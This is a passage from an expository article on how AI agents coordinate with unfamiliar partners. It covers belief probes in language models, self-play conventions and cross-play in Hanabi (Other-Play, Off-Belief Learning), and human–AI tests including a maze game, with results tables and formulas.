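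The internal beliefs were still fragile. The larger models identified which of two types an opponent was with more than 75% accuracy when they only had to compare its moves with two known strategies. Accuracy fell below 65% when they had to track two strategies for each type. The beliefs also responded less to new evidence over time. By the tenth round of a repeated game, the correlation between the models' updates and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value.

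Sobotka and colleagues then changed the internal activity to shift a model's apparent belief. In the repeated games, the model's choices moved in the direction implied by the new belief in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was close to chance. Writing the belief into the prompt affected the choices more strongly but did not consistently improve the models' scores. One reason was that the models preferred whichever action the prompt listed first. They often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was listed first, but were much less reliable when it was listed second.

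A model might respond weakly to these changes because it ignores its beliefs, or because the probe found information the model never uses. In the repeated games, the prompt also required a single-letter answer, so models could not reason in writing from a belief to an action, as current models usually can. As in EpiAgent's tests, none of the games had a common payoff.

These experiments show both wrong beliefs about the partner and poor responses to correct beliefs, and the balance depends on the model and the game. EpiAgent scores between 0.02 and 0.08 points per game lower when it uses its own guess about the partner's persona than when it is given the true one. How much it loses by responding poorly to a correct persona is unknown, because the researchers did not compare its play with the best possible response. That comparison would be easy in InfoJigsaw, where a player who knows the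 partner's private state can see exactly where the goal is. If the experimenter reveals that state and the player still clicks on the wrong object, a wrong belief cannot be the cause.

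## Conventions and unfamiliar partners

Most of the agents described so far learned to interpret their partners through self-play, so their good scores could come from a code that no other partner would understand. Researchers check for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

### Two codes that work equally well

In David Lewis's lantern game, suppose code A uses one lantern for land and two for sea, and code B reverses this. The table shows how often each pair succeeds.

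| | Receiver uses code A | Receiver uses code B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses code A | 1 | 0 |
| Sender uses code B | 0 | 1 |

In self-play, both players have the same code and score 1. If each training run settles on a code at random, two agents from different runs score an average of $(1+0+0+1)/4 = 1/2$. They would do just as well if the receiver ignored the lanterns. More self-play won't help, because each agent already has a perfect code.

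Larger codes transfer even less well. With $n$ states and $n$ signals, a receiver with an unrelated code correctly decodes one signal in $n$ on average. If two InfoJigsaw players had a separate message for each of the 64 private states, a newcomer with a different code of the same kind would identify the right state one time in 64.

### A game with too few hints

Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, the card game in which players can't see their own hands. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards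 in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight hints and regains one for each discard or completed stack. Three wrong plays end the game, with a score of zero under the official rules.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team has 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a number, so the hints can't fully identify every card.

Suppose the team has not played any red cards yet. Alice sees that Bob has one red card, the red 1, and also a yellow 1 that the team no longer needs. Telling him about his 1s would point to both cards, so she says "red". Literally, this tells him only the colour. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if he can't see any of the others, the card has a 30% chance of being playable. But suppose Alice would give this hint with probability 0.8 if the card were the red 1, and 0.1 if it were any other red card. Bob can then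 calculate

$$P(\text{red 1} \mid \text{“red”}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77$$

If the two had agreed to name a colour only when the card was playable, he could be certain. He can also ask himself why she named the colour and not the number. Bard and colleagues point out that her choice suggests he has another 1 that isn't playable, and that even beginners make inferences like these in their first game.

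Agents trained separately through self-play may give the same hint different meanings. One agent that Bard and colleagues trained used colour hints to mean that its partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play. The best agents scored 20 or more when paired with copies of themselves, but some scored almost nothing when paired with agents from other training runs.

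### Changing what agents learn in training

The Bayesian Action Decoder made conventions more powerful but no easier for outsiders to understand. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) gave the players a public belief about the hidden cards, which anyone could calculate from public information. Before each move, a shared policy assigns an action to every set of cards the player might be looking at. Once the player acts, everyone rules out the sets that were assigned a different action.

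The method averaged 24.17 points in two-player self-play, or 23.92 if losing all three lives counts as zero. About 40% of what players learned about their cards came from conventions. For example, hinting "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner should play the newest card, and the partner did so more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues report no cross-play score, but the decoding step requires both players to know the same policy. Agents trained with a later version, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

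Other-Play changes the partner an agent trains with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so they match a stranger only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that both players can single out.

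To find such choices, Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In Hanabi, $\phi$ shuffles the colours, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A rule such as "red means play your newest card" then works only when red stays red, which happens one time in five. But Other-Play can't solve the lantern game, because every strategy scores 1/2 if training swaps the two signals half the time.

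Numbers in Hanabi have an order, so Other-Play can't shuffle them, and its agents tend to rely on number hints. In an example from *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), the team has played the red 1 and red 2, and a player has just drawn the red 3. The partner says "3", and the player takes this to mean the card is red and plays it.

Off-Belief Learning goes further and changes what agents assume about earlier moves. In the method of Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, an agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $h$ is what the agent has observed and $x$ is a possible full history of the game, the agent maximises

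$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim b_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(x)\big]$$

where $b_{\pi_0}$ is the belief the agent would have if $\pi_0$ had chosen every past move. Usually $\pi_0$ is random. A random player would be just as likely to say "red" about a 5 as about a 1, so the agent learns only the colour from the hint.

A small game shows the effect. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stops and gains 0.5. Agents trained by self-play used the bulb and scored 10 with themselves. In cross-play, they scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the bulb as random, so guessing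 would gain him nothing on average and he would stop instead. Alice therefore does better by letting him see the animal, and the pair reliably score $10 - 5 = 5$.

Researchers can then repeat the process, so that a level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and so on. Each repetition adds one step of pragmatic inference, as in RSA. In theory, every run should arrive at the same policy.

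The next table shows average two-player scores, with lost games counted as zero. The imitation agent learned from records of people's games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.92 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
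| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents also differed in network design, so their cross-play test was harder. Level 1 scored nearly 21 points without any conventions, so conventions add only about three points in self-play.

### How unfamiliar is the partner?

Cross-play usually pairs agents trained by the same method, which may still have a lot in common. Other-Play agents scored 22.81 with another Other-Play agent but only 4.05 with one trained to prefer colour hints. Level-4 agents scored higher with the colour agent (21.78) than with the other (14.46). *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this weakness of cross-play by pairing Other-Play agents built with different implementation details, such as the type of neural network.

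Tests with people suggest the problem is serious. In the Other-Play study, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. With people, it averaged 9.15 and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people and lost all three lives in 45% of games. Both averages with people include points scored before a loss.

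Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players to make such tests cheaper to repeat (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*). They trained agents on more than 100,000 two-player games and 46,000 three-player games from a website whose players share a set of written conventions. They then improved these agents with reinforcement learning that penalized departures from human play. The table shows how other agents performed with these stand-ins.

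| Agent | Two players, mean (median) | Three players, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
| Trained with an agent that imitates people | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |

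The best two-player agent was trained without any human games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, did much better in two-player games when its prompt described the conventions. Even then, its median score was zero because it lost all its lives in at least half of the games. In three-player games, it had the highest average score of the agents tested, with or without the description. Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games with DeepSeek-R1, against 1,000 with each of the other agents.

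### Language models at the Hanabi table

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models without special training for the game, found that GPT-4 Turbo averaged 13.3 points with a copy of itself, compared with about 24 for the specialised agents. Without a separate step for interpreting the partner's move, it scored 10.3, and without a further step that checked its own move, it scored 4.3.

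However, GPT-4 Turbo lost little when its partner changed. It scored 15.0 with a level-1 Off-Belief agent and 12.0 with a level-4 agent, compared with 13.7 in self-play on the same deals. SAD fell from 23.7 in self-play to 11.3 and 8.0 with the same two partners. Agashe and colleagues conclude that language models are robust to unfamiliar partners, but each average comes from only three games. The level-1 agent is also unusually easy to understand because it uses no conventions.

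*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, the 2026 study that used o3's ratings to train a small model, tested 17 language models with three kinds of prompt. Each model worked in teams of two to five copies of itself.

| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Watson | The current state of the game and what hints have directly told each player |
| Sherlock | The same, plus a program's list of what each card could still be, advice on strategy and instructions to estimate probabilities |
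| Mycroft | Its own notes from the previous turn instead of the program's list |

Models trained to reason before answering generally scored above 13, and the others scored below 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18. Sherlock usually helped the reasoning models but lowered the scores of all but one of the others. An earlier workshop version, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, reported that experienced people and specialised agents consistently scored above 20. The later paper gives a range of about 18 to 23 for experienced people, so the best models may be close to the weaker end of that group. Both the 2026 study and *LLM-Coordination* credit a team with the cards it played before losing its last life, so their scores are higher than they would be under the official rules.

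A Hanabi player also has to remember what earlier hints revealed, and cards change position as players use them. When models had to keep their own notes instead of using the program's list, o3 scored about 1.2 points less, Grok 3 Mini about 2.1 less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini each about 3.7 less. A hint can therefore fail because of poor memory, even if both players would interpret it the same way.

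Training greatly improved the small model, a version of Qwen. Imitating games by stronger models raised its Hanabi score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning on o3's ratings raised the score from about 4.8 to 12.3 points with the Sherlock prompt and by 6.6 points with Mycroft. This was within about three points of o4-mini. The model's win rate also rose from about 61% to 72% in a game where ten agents choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target. The Hanabi gains come from self-play, so they don't show whether the model would be a better partner for anyone else.

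The study tested one mixture of model families, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok player and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Even when Grok took only a fifth of the turns, the score rose by about 1.7 points. The two models' conventions evidently didn't clash as badly as those in the lantern game, where a mixed pair with opposite codes does worse than either pair of copies. But the models may have been relying mainly on literal hints, and so had few conventions that could clash.

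### A human partner who can say anything

*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) adapted the maze game Gnomes at Night for a study with 150 people. Players can write whatever they like, whereas Hanabi players can't simply say "play your red card". Two players take turns moving one piece through a nine-by-nine maze. Each sees a different set of walls, which block only that player's moves, and only one can see the treasure.

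The agent uses GPT-3.5 to translate each human message into one of nine flags. Five stand for moves (up, down, left, right or stay), and the others mean accept, reject, question or no response. A planning program then searches possible sequences of moves. At first it assumes the person can move in any direction. If the agent asks "Can you move right?" and the person replies that there is a wall, the program records the rejection and stops planning that move from that square. If two moves look equally good, it chooses the one the person asked for.

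In a test on conversations between people, GPT-3.5 chose the right flag for 74% of messages but predicted the next move correctly only 53% of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as support for interpreting messages separately from choosing moves. Even so, about a quarter of the flags were wrong, and the agent sometimes recorded walls that didn't exist.

People reached the treasure in fewer turns with this agent than with a silent version in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant. Pairs of people still did better. The agent had no advantage over the silent version in the last round, in which a long wall blocked the way to the treasure. The players needed a plan several moves long, but a flag could express only the next move.

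The agent also lacked a human sense of when to speak, even though it shared a language with its human partners and they could understand its requests. Two people working together sent about seven messages each per round, whereas the agent sent 17.6 and its human partner 9.2. The agent's messages were also about twice as long as its partner's.

### What a shared language settles

One view is that language models avoid the problem of incompatible codes because they learn from human text. Two models that both speak English already share meanings for "land" and "sea", so they could solve the lantern game at once if they could use words. The results of the mixed Hanabi teams fit this view, as do those of the negotiation model that Liao and colleagues trained by self-play. That model's peak score with people was almost as high as its score with a copy of itself, although it agreed on far fewer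 efficient splits with people.

The opposing view is that agents who share a language agree on what words literally mean but may have different habits of implying things. Bob knows English, so he knows what "red" means, but not whether Alice would mention the colour of a card he shouldn't play. The models in the 2026 Hanabi study had different habits even with identical prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until the team had lost two lives and then played cautiously, while Grok 3 Mini avoided losing lives throughout. The same discard or risky play could therefore mean different things depending on which model made it. In the maze experiments, some mixed pairs did worse than either model did when paired with a copy of itself.

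Both views can be right, depending on how much the players can say. When messages are long enough, a player can state what it means or agree on a notation first, so conventions about what a message implies matter less. They matter more under a limit such as InfoJigsaw's two words or Hanabi's limited number of hints. The cross-play evidence for language models under such limits is still thin, consisting mainly of three games per pairing in *LLM-Coordination*, one mixture of two model families, and DeepSeek-R1's games with the human stand-ins. In the two-player version of those games, giving DeepSeek-R1 a written description of the conventions raised its score by about 4.5 points, so it had evidently not been using all of them already. It still scored less than half as much as the Off-Belief agent, which had no such description, so unfamiliar conventions were only part of its difficulty.
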